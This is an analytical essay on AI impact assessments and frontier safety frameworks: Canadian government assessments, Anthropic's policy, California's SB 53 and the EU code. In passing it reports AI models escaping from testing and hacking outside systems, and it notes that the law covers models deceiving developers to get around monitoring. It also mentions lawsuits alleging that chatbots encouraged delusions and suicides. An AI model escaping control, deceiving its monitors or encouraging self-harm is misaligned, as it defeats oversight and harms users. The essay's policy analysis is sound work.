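Johnson and Heidari put the students in teams of three or four and gave each student the role of machine-learning scientist, product manager or user representative. Every team worked for an invented company whose AI could hold a realistic video conversation. For half the class, the product was a general chatbot whose users could describe the kind of person they wanted to talk to. For the other half, it was a version that conducted first interviews with job applicants.

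Each team completed one of three forms. Canada's form and the US government's Chief Information Officers' form, then still a trial version, are interactive web pages with mostly closed questions. Microsoft's form is a document with mostly open questions and a table where the team lists everyone with a stake in the product and what each might gain or lose.

Before and after the exercise, the students individually named the three issues their company should handle most carefully. They also chose the most urgent of seven values, which included fairness, safety and privacy, and rated their excitement and concern about generative AI from 1 to 5.

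Before they saw any form, the students were already worried about accuracy, privacy, biased data, unfairness to protected groups, and whether users would know they were talking to a machine. These familiar concerns must have come from somewhere other than the forms, perhaps the course or the news.

### What changed after the exercise

Half the students chose a different value as most urgent the second time. Students assessing the hiring product were more likely to choose fairness, while many more of those assessing the general chatbot chose safety or human autonomy.

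The lists of issues are better evidence that the forms made a difference. Only students who had used Microsoft's form, five in all, newly named stereotyping as a top concern. Several who had used the American form worried about how a general chatbot would affect children. Each form explicitly mentioned the issue its users raised, and only the American form had a question about children.

| Form | Students | Average concern before and after, out of 5 | Examples of concerns afterwards |
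|---|---|---|---|
| US Chief Information Officers | 12 | 4.08, then 4.50 | Effects on children |
| Canada | 12 | 4.08, then 4.17 | Whether anyone can audit the model; who automation will replace |
| Microsoft | 14 | 3.86, then 4.29 | Stereotyping; job displacement |

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. For stereotyping, a rough calculation gives about a 0.4% chance that all five students would have had Microsoft's form if the form made no difference and the five were equally likely to be any of the 38.

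That figure makes the result look stronger than it is. Teammates had just spent much of the class talking to each other, so one student could have given the idea to three others. No team had more than four members, so the five came from at least two teams, but possibly only two. Johnson and Heidari also noticed the pattern after reading all the answers, and with so many topics, one or two would probably cluster on a single form by chance. The main reason to think the form was responsible is that it contained the topic.

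The forms also led students to issues that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, such as job displacement. One student who used the Canadian form wrote about the economic effects of automation and who it would replace. The form's yes/no question about major effects on staff may have prompted this, although it covers the organisation's own employees rather than the wider economy.

These results support the claim that a form changes what people notice, but not the claim that forms narrow attention to harms that are easy to audit. Job losses and effects on children are hard to measure before launch, yet the students thought of them more after using a form. But all three forms were written for AI, so the study can't show whether a privacy or product-safety form would have produced a narrower list.

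### What the students thought the forms missed

Some students found their form narrow. One wrote that Microsoft's form "doesn't address broader issues beyond privacy and non-discrimination". Others complained that multiple-choice questions, such as one about the role humans would play in the system, forced them to pick one answer when several applied.

A student who used the Canadian form said that none of its questions made the team think critically about accessibility or about which groups the product might harm most. A government assessment from the same year, on a form with the same version number, does include a yes/no question about barriers for people with disabilities. The question may have been added in a small update after the class, or the team may have clicked "no" and moved on. If they did see it, it wasn't enough to make them think critically about accessibility. The government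 has since added more questions on the subject.

Several students couldn't tell how the Canadian form turned their answers into a score, and one wanted to see which other choices would have lowered it. Showing this could help a careful designer, but also an official who wants a lower impact level. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores from such tools can create new risks when people misinterpret them, especially if the tool lacks documentation and guidance.

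Students with the general chatbot struggled with all three forms because they couldn't say what people would use it for. The problem was worst on the Canadian form, which requires a description of the decision the system will help make. One student pointed out that the issues would depend on the industry and that the form had no way of identifying them.

### How much the classroom study can prove

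The study's main weakness is that every student used a form. An hour's discussion with three classmates would probably have changed some minds even without a form, and a student who couldn't decide between safety and privacy might have answered differently five minutes later. To separate these effects from the form's, the researchers would have needed a group that discussed the same product with a blank sheet of paper.

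The numbers are also small. Average concern rose by 0.08 points among users of the Canadian form, compared with 0.42 and 0.43 for the other two. The Canadian form had only 12 users, so its rise amounts to a net total of one point. The American form's rise amounts to a net total of five points, also across 12 users. A few students answering differently could have reversed the order.

Johnson and Heidari designed the questionnaires to take up to 15 minutes in total, and teams that hadn't finished their form when the class time ran out had to stop. Topics near the end of a long form may therefore have had less effect.

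Johnson and Heidari acknowledge that a classroom differs from a company. The students had no experience of recruitment, were given only a paragraph about the product, and weren't told who would review their answers. They also had no reason to hide anything, whereas an employee who thinks of a serious harm may leave it off the form because writing it down would delay the launch. Role play doesn't reproduce that pressure very well, so the study is better evidence about what people think of than about what organisations record.

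### People who do assessments at work

Research with practitioners has focused on making assessments more usable. Johnson and Heidari mention OpenLoop, an experiment in which researchers worked with ten European AI companies to design a new assessment. For *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), researchers interviewed AI compliance experts and developed a template from the EU AI Act, a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the international standard ISO 42001.

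When the researchers compared their final template with a baseline, people rated both as highly adaptable to different uses of AI and to different roles in an organisation. That is useful to know before asking a whole company to adopt one. But two equally adaptable templates can still lead people to notice different harms, so the ratings are weak evidence of what people will notice. A template developed from three regulatory documents may also have the same gaps as those documents.

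In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues report on 107 assessments they conducted with people who build personalisation, recommendation and subscription systems at a large online platform. They argue that researchers know too little about practitioners' experience of carrying out assessments, and that the industry lacks a standard approach. Without a standard, it is harder to study the effect of templates, because two companies that list different harms may also have different forms, products and staff. The 107 assessments can't separate these causes either, because they all come from one platform.

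Who takes part may matter as much as the form. In the classroom, another student spoke for the users. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, write about a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot run by the city of San José, California. During the assessment, a front-page article broke the news of the pilot. Young and Kneese ask how organisations respond after an assessment has produced evidence, which researchers can't learn from a questionnaire given to the assessors straight afterwards.

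### A visa assessment and the people waiting for visas

Completed assessments show what officials chose to record about a real system. In January 2022 Canada's immigration department, IRCC, published one for the software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. Das and colleagues compared the assessment with Reddit posts by people applying to enter Canada.

The software sorts applications by complexity and can decide that a routine applicant is eligible. An officer then checks for other problems, such as security concerns, and makes the final decision. Only officers can refuse anyone. IRCC gave the system an impact level of 2, "moderate", but rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", mainly because it only sorts applications and approves eligibility.

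In a technical review, Canada's National Research Council praised the model, a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple splits that a person can follow. The reviewers also suggested trying more complicated models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the public record for the system, says the review dates from 2018 and doesn't cover everything in the 2019 directive on automated decisions.

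Applicants don't benefit much from a model that experts can read. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums and used software to sort them into 42 groups by topic. Three groups were specifically about visitor visas. They contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, which the researchers then read closely.

Many applicants were trying to work out what the officials wanted. One described a friend who applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and officials refused him, citing insufficient finances. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up, or whether a family should apply together. People answered with their own experiences, which probably help applicants in common circumstances more than those in unusual ones.

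Waiting was another main topic. In one exchange, applicants discussed a posted processing time that had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, while someone else had heard back after 270. People were planning weddings, university courses and new jobs around these guesses. One woman had applied for her parents and brother to visit over the summer, and officials refused. She applied again for her parents after learning she was pregnant, and worried that another refusal would hurt their chances.

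Das and colleagues also found that the assessment discussed bias testing by gender but did not substantially address nationality or wealth, which applicants saw as central. Visa rules take money into account, so a difference between rich and poor applicants isn't necessarily caused by the software. The difference could still be worth recording, because software can apply a rule to far more people than one officer can.

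The Reddit posts can't show how common these experiences were. People who were approved quickly have less reason to ask strangers for advice, and the researchers couldn't retrieve deleted posts. Applicants rarely mentioned the software. They wrote about refusals, which officers decide, and delays, which may come from the backlog.

The software may even have shortened the wait. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says the software helps shorten processing times by picking out simple cases, such as some from people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. To check this, IRCC would need to compare waiting times before and after it introduced the software, separately for routine and complex applications. Das and colleagues don't have those figures.

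### Why officials wrote "little to no impact"

A similar assessment from 2023, which gives more of the department's reasoning, covers two tools that sort applications for work permits from people already in Canada. The tools use rules written by staff, with no machine learning, and can approve eligibility but not refuse it. IRCC answered "yes" when asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, but then rated all five kinds of effect, including those on health and economic interests, as "little to no impact".

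Those answers are consistent if one question is about the decision and the other is about the tool. Losing a work permit is serious, but an officer decides whether that happens. The department stated that the tools themselves do not cause negative impacts.

A lack of writing space doesn't explain the low ratings here. Das and colleagues criticise the form for having only nine long-answer questions about risk, but this 2023 version has a box for an explanation after each of the five ratings. Open questions let a thoughtful official describe a harm, but they also allow stock answers. In four of the five boxes, the department wrote nearly the same sentence, that the tools would only sort applications and automate some positive decisions. It didn't discuss what a late permit might do to someone's health or earnings.

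The assessment does mention delay, as a problem the tools will solve. The department called faster decisions the main benefit and mentioned that clients were unhappy with the wait. When asked what would happen without the tools, it chose an answer about service that is not timely or efficient. It expected all applications to move faster, because officers would have more time for the complicated ones.

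That could well happen, but it depends on what the department does with the time it saves. Suppose 1,000 applications arrive at once and each takes an officer one hour. Officers have 100 hours a week between them and take the applications in random order, so they finish in ten weeks and the average wait is five weeks. A tool then cuts the work on 600 routine applications to 15 minutes each, and officers do those first. The other 400 still take an hour each.

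| Invented case | Average wait, routine | Average wait, complex | Average wait, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, 100 hours a week | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Tool, 100 hours a week | 0.75 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 1.85 weeks |
| Tool, 50 hours a week | 1.5 weeks | 7 weeks | 3.7 weeks |

If staffing stays the same, everyone gains, as IRCC expected. But if the department moves half the staff elsewhere, people with complex applications wait two weeks longer than before, even though the tool has rejected no applications and the overall average has improved. A report giving only the average would show a success. Das and colleagues raise the same worry about visitor visas, where people with routine cases are likely to gain most from the sorting.

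The work-permit assessment describes regular checks on whether officers would reach the same positive decisions as the tools. These checks help find wrong approvals, but they would not show that one group was waiting longer than another. The passage describing them doesn't mention comparing waiting times.

The form's origin might partly explain this. Of the 52 risk points the tools received, 22 came from questions about data and five from the ratings of effects on people and the environment. But officials could still have listed lost wages under economic interests. They seem to have thought the question was about harm the tools could cause on their own, and a form designed from scratch could be misread the same way. A direct question, such as "Who might wait longer because of this system?", would be harder to answer with the standard sentence.

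### Seven assessments at the same level

The visa and work-permit tools were not unusual. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a member of Parliament, lists the seven assessments the department had published by then. All seven systems were at Level 2, and four of them used AI. The seven included software for detecting fraud trends, tools for processing applications from people who sponsor refugees, and a system for Ukrainians seeking emergency travel.

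One possible reason is that many of the systems work in much the same way, approving simple cases and leaving the rest to officers. Level 2 also covers a wide range of scores. Officials may also have copied earlier answers or aimed for a level with fewer requirements. We can't tell from the list of levels which of these happened, but the public could learn very little from the final level about how the seven systems differed.

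Employment and Social Development Canada scored its employment insurance tool at 30 points, which put it at Level 1 rather than Level 2. At Level 1, the department didn't need to analyse how the system affects people of different genders and backgrounds.

The immigration department told Parliament that nobody had found it in breach of the directive, that it had received a perfect score in a government compliance review, and that it had published more assessments than any other department. An organisation can do everything the template requires and still say very little about waiting, so more checks on whether departments complete the form would not help with that.

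### Tools that don't need an assessment

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says a tool needs an assessment only if it makes or recommends an administrative decision about a client. The department marks the assessment "not required" for tools that sort study permit applications, visitor visa applications made inside Canada, and applications from seasonal farm workers returning from Mexico.

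According to the department, these tools assign applications to officers. If one of them put a student's file in a slow queue, she could miss the start of term without anyone deciding whether she was eligible. The visitor visa system from the Reddit study was assessed only because its sorting was part of a larger system that also approves people.

This gap seems to come more from administrative law than from environmental or privacy assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says it organised the form around government policy, ethics and administrative law as they apply to automated decisions. The form is therefore better suited to recording a wrongful refusal, which is a decision with a date and a reason, than a longer queue, which has neither. This example supports the idea that older procedures shape what gets recorded, although the influence here was a body of law rather than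 another assessment form.

Requiring an assessment for every piece of software that moves a file would be excessive. Many of these tools use a few rules, and an office has to send applications to somebody. The government could instead require an assessment whenever a tool changes the order in which people wait for something important.

IRCC uses software to approve some electronic travel authorisations, including making the final decision. The software has no assessment because the department developed it before the requirement existed, so this gap is unrelated to what the form can detect.

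### The federal AI register

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of its AI systems, which gives a wider view than the completed assessments. Das, Tessono and colleagues (*Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026) studied all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found few completed impact assessments. They also cite a separate count of 303 automated tools, only 4% of which had a government assessment that the public could read.

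The missing assessments aren't all failures to comply. About 86% of the systems on the register are for government employees, and many of them translate, summarise or search documents. A department that uses software to transcribe its meetings, for example, has no decision about a client to assess. About 44% of all the systems, many of them also for employees, were still in development. Without knowing how many of the 409 systems fall under the directive, nobody can work out from the register what share of the required assessments is missing.

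The register is itself a kind of template, with the same fields for every system. Das, Tessono and colleagues list fields for a system's users, capabilities, data sources, developer and results, and for the collections of personal information it uses. They don't mention one for possible harms. About 21% of the entries report using personal information, and 24% don't specify their data practices at all, so even a topic with its own field can be left out.

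Departments mostly describe results in terms of efficiency, such as smaller backlogs or less work for staff. In some entries, they openly call a system a pilot or an experiment. In others, they stress its accuracy and reliability, and many entries don't mention errors. The border agency uses one tool to match travellers' names and flag people who might be high-risk. The register shows that this tool draws on 28 collections of personal information, but includes almost nothing about how officers check the matches. A traveller who shares a name with a suspect would probably care more about those checks than about the number of collections.

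Das, Tessono and colleagues studied the register's text, not the systems themselves, so a department may have trained its officers carefully without mentioning it in a short entry. The lead author did the first round of coding alone, using a framework that focuses on officials' discretion, and the team then settled disagreements by discussion. Researchers looking for environmental effects would probably have noticed different omissions.

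Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that has summarised immigration applications for officers since 2018, doesn't appear on the register under that name. Immigration lawyers have worried that officers might rely on its summaries without reading the full file, and have complained of refusal letters with generic reasons. According to Das and colleagues, IRCC says that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. On its own website, IRCC lists a processing aid that gathers application details into one spreadsheet, apparently Chinook, and says its impact assessment is "in progress".

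## How frontier safety frameworks were assembled from borrowed parts

Johnson and Heidari's students struggled to assess a general chatbot because they couldn't say what people would use it for. Companies that build the most capable AI models have the same problem. Since 2023 many of them have published frontier safety frameworks, under which a company tests whether a model has certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if it does. The frameworks mostly leave aside the question of what people will use the model for.

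Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within a few months. By June 2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies built their frameworks largely from methods that other industries had tried, but those industries had accident records, known failure rates and outside inspectors, and AI companies had very little of this.

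### Safety levels from biology laboratories

In the United States, four biosafety levels set the precautions for laboratory work with dangerous organisms. Students can handle a harmless strain of *E. coli* at an open bench (level 1), but anyone working with Ebola needs a sealed laboratory and usually a suit with its own air supply (level 4). Scientists can assign a level with some confidence because they have seen what the organism does to people and laboratories have decades of experience with accidental infections among staff. American laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens must also register with the government and let inspectors in.

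Anthropic (2023) modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. Level 1 covered models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as chess programs, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and act without human help. Levels 2 and 3 each came with containment measures, to prevent the model from being stolen or escaping, and deployment measures, to limit what users could do with it. Containment transfers fairly well from laboratories, but deployment has no close equivalent there, because AI companies earn money by giving customers access to their models, while laboratories don't supply dangerous pathogens to the public.

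Anthropic itself pointed out that the top biosafety levels include pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. The company therefore left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a level 3 model, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each next level in advance, having decided that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company keeps the level names for existing safeguards but calls a preset list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Chemical and biological weapons remain at the top of the policy's table of dangerous abilities, so the company's concern about them has outlasted most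 of the biosafety scheme that may have helped to establish it.

### Risk thresholds from reactors and aircraft

The Frontier Model Forum also names nuclear energy and aviation as sources. Nuclear engineers work out the chance of a serious accident from records of how often the plant's parts fail. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 1,000,000 attempts. A flood could disable both at once, so engineers estimate the risk from shared causes separately. The regulator can then compare the total with a limit. A common American benchmark is one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Aircraft designers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours.

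AI companies can't yet do this. According to the forum, their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers tend to come from experts instead of historical data. In an invented example, experts believe that between 0.1 and 1 groups a year seriously try to start an epidemic, and that each attempt would have a 0.1% to 10% chance of success with a model's help. Multiplying the low figures gives one successful attack in 10,000 years, and multiplying the high figures gives one in 10 years. If the company's limit were one in 1,000 years, it couldn't use this estimate to decide whether to release the model.

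Unlike mechanical failures, attackers also adapt to safeguards, so even a good record of past attacks might be a poor guide to the next one. The forum notes that aviation's methods deal more with unintended failures than with deliberate misuse.

This is probably one reason frameworks rely so much on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A company can at least test what its model can do. But ability is only a proxy for danger, like the pollutant levels in Metcalf and colleagues' river example, and there are no decades of research connecting ability to deaths.

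### Safety cases from oil platforms

In 1988 explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has identified and controlled the major hazards. Operators have some freedom in how they argue, but they can't run the platform until the regulator accepts the case. Inspectors can then check whether the platform matches the document.

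Safety cases partly inspired Anthropic's 2024 policy revision, and similar arguments have since replaced the plan for higher levels. For each dangerous ability, the current policy describes a "strong argument" that a developer should make, for example that using or stealing the model won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This suits a technology that changes every few months, because developers can present new evidence without waiting for a rule change.

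A safety case also needs a reader who can reject it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate, and then inform the board. Outside review is compulsory only in some cases, mainly when a model can automate AI research and the company has cut so much from the public report that outsiders couldn't judge it. Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the approval of a trust that helps govern the company, though they may publish their criticisms. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations do this kind of review, but thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' arguments are good enough.

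California has started to create some of the missing institutions. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that sets up government-approved auditors and another that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor.

### A biological threat, step by step

Companies use different terms, but most would use their frameworks to assess a biological threat in roughly the same way. A company first chooses which areas of risk its framework will cover. Biology is an obvious candidate because a deliberately released disease could kill a very large number of people.

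Next, the company's staff and outside experts describe a threat scenario using threat modelling, a technique from cybersecurity and national security. They might imagine three people with undergraduate science degrees who want to spread a known pathogen. The experts would list what the group has to do, work out where it would probably fail, and ask whether a model could help it past those points.

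The company derives a capability threshold from the scenario. A model crosses Anthropic's current threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. A separate threshold for new kinds of weapon applies if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

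The company then tests the model. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because someone can know a lot of biology and still fail at laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large trial of laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before the results are in.

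In May 2025, Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards anyway. They include software that scans questions and answers and blocks dangerous ones, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and better protection against theft. Under that month's version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one but the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that it needed no others. Under the current version, the company publishes a report every three to six months on the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it.

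Anthropic says the process made it build stronger safeguards. The process was less useful for persuading other companies and governments to act, because Anthropic couldn't say for certain that a model had crossed the threshold.

The result also depends on what the company compares its model with. In 2023 Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks. As of 2025, Meta looked for outcomes that nobody could already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparisons like Meta's can lead to "risk creep". If each of ten new models raised the chance of an attack by 10% compared with the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make an attack about 2.6 times as likely.

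### What a risk needs to enter the sequence

The forum argues that frameworks are most valuable when a model makes a danger worse than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen suddenly or be irreversible. It sees an emerging consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour, such as a model pursuing aims that conflict with human intentions.

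These are reasonable criteria for a policy whose strongest remedy is to hold a model back. If a harm could be sudden and irreversible, the company has to act beforehand. It can often correct biased or offensive answers after release, and many developers have other policies for such problems.

The forum also reasons that governments generally recognise these extreme risks, which makes the risks "especially well-suited" to the safety and security engineering methods that inspired the frameworks. That doesn't prove that companies chose these risks because they fit the borrowed methods, since anyone worried about mass deaths would probably have started with weapons.

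In practice, a risk needs an identifiable attacker or a model behaving in an identifiable way before anyone can write a threat scenario. Testers must be able to measure the relevant ability before release, and the outcome must be sudden and severe enough to count as a catastrophe.

A slow loss of trust in democratic institutions, caused partly by AI-written propaganda, would meet almost none of a frontier safety framework's criteria. Campaigners, advertisers, foreign governments and teenagers might all contribute, so there is no single attacker. Models have been able to write persuasive text for years, and trust wouldn't collapse on a particular day. Holding back one model would achieve little, because people could use another. That is a good reason to seek a different remedy, but a company that relied on its framework to find risks might never look for one.

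The forum's list includes autonomous behaviour, which makes it harder to argue that frameworks include only familiar risks. The forum calls the risks of autonomous behaviour "entirely novel" and says there are no established ways to assess them. In 2023 Anthropic made them testable by choosing a set of tasks and treating a 50% success rate as an early sign of danger.

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that automate research, partly because very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. This harm needs no attacker and would affect many people at once. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, and to be likely to accelerate further. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and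 admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Evidently, a collective risk can enter a framework if the company cares enough to develop a measure for it.

### Kasirzadeh's critique of the measurements

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats Anthropic's 2023 policy as a way to measure catastrophic risk. Nobody can observe that risk directly, so the company inferred it from a model's abilities, its test results and the conditions of its use, and then assigned a safety level. Kasirzadeh asks whether the level reflects the risk and whether different assessors would assign the same one.

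Kasirzadeh also argues that Anthropic's policy couldn't capture some harms. Anthropic assessed models one at a time, so an attacker might combine several that had each passed. The policy also counted only devastation "directly caused" by a model. Anthropic deliberately excluded wider social processes in which AI plays an indirect role, calling them important but outside the policy's scope. Kasirzadeh objects that indirect causes can also lead to catastrophe, for instance if advanced models set off an arms race between states.

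Kasirzadeh also doubts the accuracy of the measurements. Anthropic gave "thousands of deaths" as an example of a catastrophe without justifying the figure, and a company could argue for a higher one to escape stricter rules. Red-teamers, the testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, may be less inventive than real attackers. The levels had no upper limit, unlike the four biosafety levels, so a company could put off difficult safeguards to a level it hadn't yet defined. It was also unclear who would be accountable if a company assigned a dangerous model to too low a level.

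Some of these objections no longer apply in the same form. Anthropic has stopped planning higher levels, and its current description of catastrophic risk mentions neither a number of deaths nor a direct cause. It refers to harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could include a slow breakdown. But the table of thresholds still covers only weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Without a number, readers also have to guess how large a disaster must be to qualify.

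Kasirzadeh's remedies for the missing harms are more speculative. They include simulators for interacting models and tools for tracing long chains of causes, both of which Kasirzadeh admits would be very hard to build. Other suggestions are more practical, such as releasing models in stages and making companies pay more when they misclassify a model. A financial penalty could partly make up for the lack of inspectors if someone outside the company could detect the error.

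### From company policy to state law

California's SB 53 made the voluntary frameworks a legal requirement. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. These are companies with revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the company chooses the thresholds. The legislature noted in the law's opening findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice".

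The legislature did set its own definition of catastrophic risk. The definition has a much lower threshold for the scale of harm than Anthropic's and is looser about causes, but it covers only harm that arises in particular ways.

| Definition | Scale of harm | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A model directly causes the harm, which wouldn't have happened otherwise |
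| SB 53, in AGORA | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | A model materially contributes, through one of three listed kinds of conduct |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats, with no figures | Not specified |

The law covers three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, and carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. These closely match the Frontier Model Forum's three areas. The law also excludes information available from public sources other than an AI model, much as the forum leaves out risks that existing tools already create.

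Suppose a model gives wrong advice about medicines in thousands of conversations, and 500 people suffer serious injuries over a year. That is ten times the law's figure of 50, but the injuries come from separate incidents and bad advice isn't on the list. A harder case is a model that steals $100,000 from each of 20,000 companies, or $2 billion in total. The law doesn't define "single incident", so a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 20,000.

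The bar for reporting incidents is also high. Developers must report a loss of control, for example, only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

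SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider which models and developers the law should cover, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. No review of that definition is scheduled, though the legislature can change it at any time.

Other states have copied the approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a nearly identical definition, including the words "single incident", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

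*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers still know too little to write detailed rules. This is a good reason to start with the companies' own methods. But a law that collects evidence about three kinds of conduct will produce much less about anything else. Anthropic now handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document because it doesn't use the law's definition in its own policy.

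### The EU code and its search for other risks

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation appears in neither the forum's areas nor California's definition. It can work gradually, by shifting the beliefs or behaviour of many people, so the code includes a risk that doesn't depend on a single disastrous event.

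The code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The forum reports only that "some developers" research unknown or emerging risks. Under the code, a company could identify the slow loss of trust in institutions as a risk and would then have to analyse it. But the company conducts the search itself, and a team used to threat modelling might well find more risks involving attackers and weapons. A risk also counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely.

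Some of the code's management rules also resemble those of older industries. The code requires companies to decide who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these roles to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Clear ownership may matter most when companies search for risks outside the usual categories, because probably no team is working on those risks yet.

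The EU rules now have an outside enforcer, unlike the companies' voluntary frameworks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. A company that skips the search for other risks therefore has more to lose than under a policy that only its own executives enforce.

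## Which risks frontier safety frameworks track and which they miss

Companies that sign the EU code must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, but they promise very little of this searching in their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies and gave nine of them 0% for commitments to find unknown risks before release. The companies mostly track a short list of known dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. They had partly anticipated one problem that surfaced in 2026, when AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests. But the leading companies' lists didn't cover the harm alleged in a series of lawsuits, that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions and suicides.

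### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It covers the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had made the promise but not published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. The twelve are therefore probably more careful about safety than the industry as a whole.

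Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that combined risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking with the practices of AI companies. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A bare mention earns 10%, and a moderately detailed commitment earns 50%. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked every score.

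The risk tolerance scores show how this works. Ideally, a company would state a limit, such as a chance below 1% a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Meta got 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, 10% for hoping to put numbers on risks, and 0% for combining severity with probability, which it didn't do. These three scores average about 28% and make up four-fifths of the risk tolerance score. The other fifth covers how a company decides what risk to accept. Meta got 0% for that, which brought its risk tolerance score to 22%.

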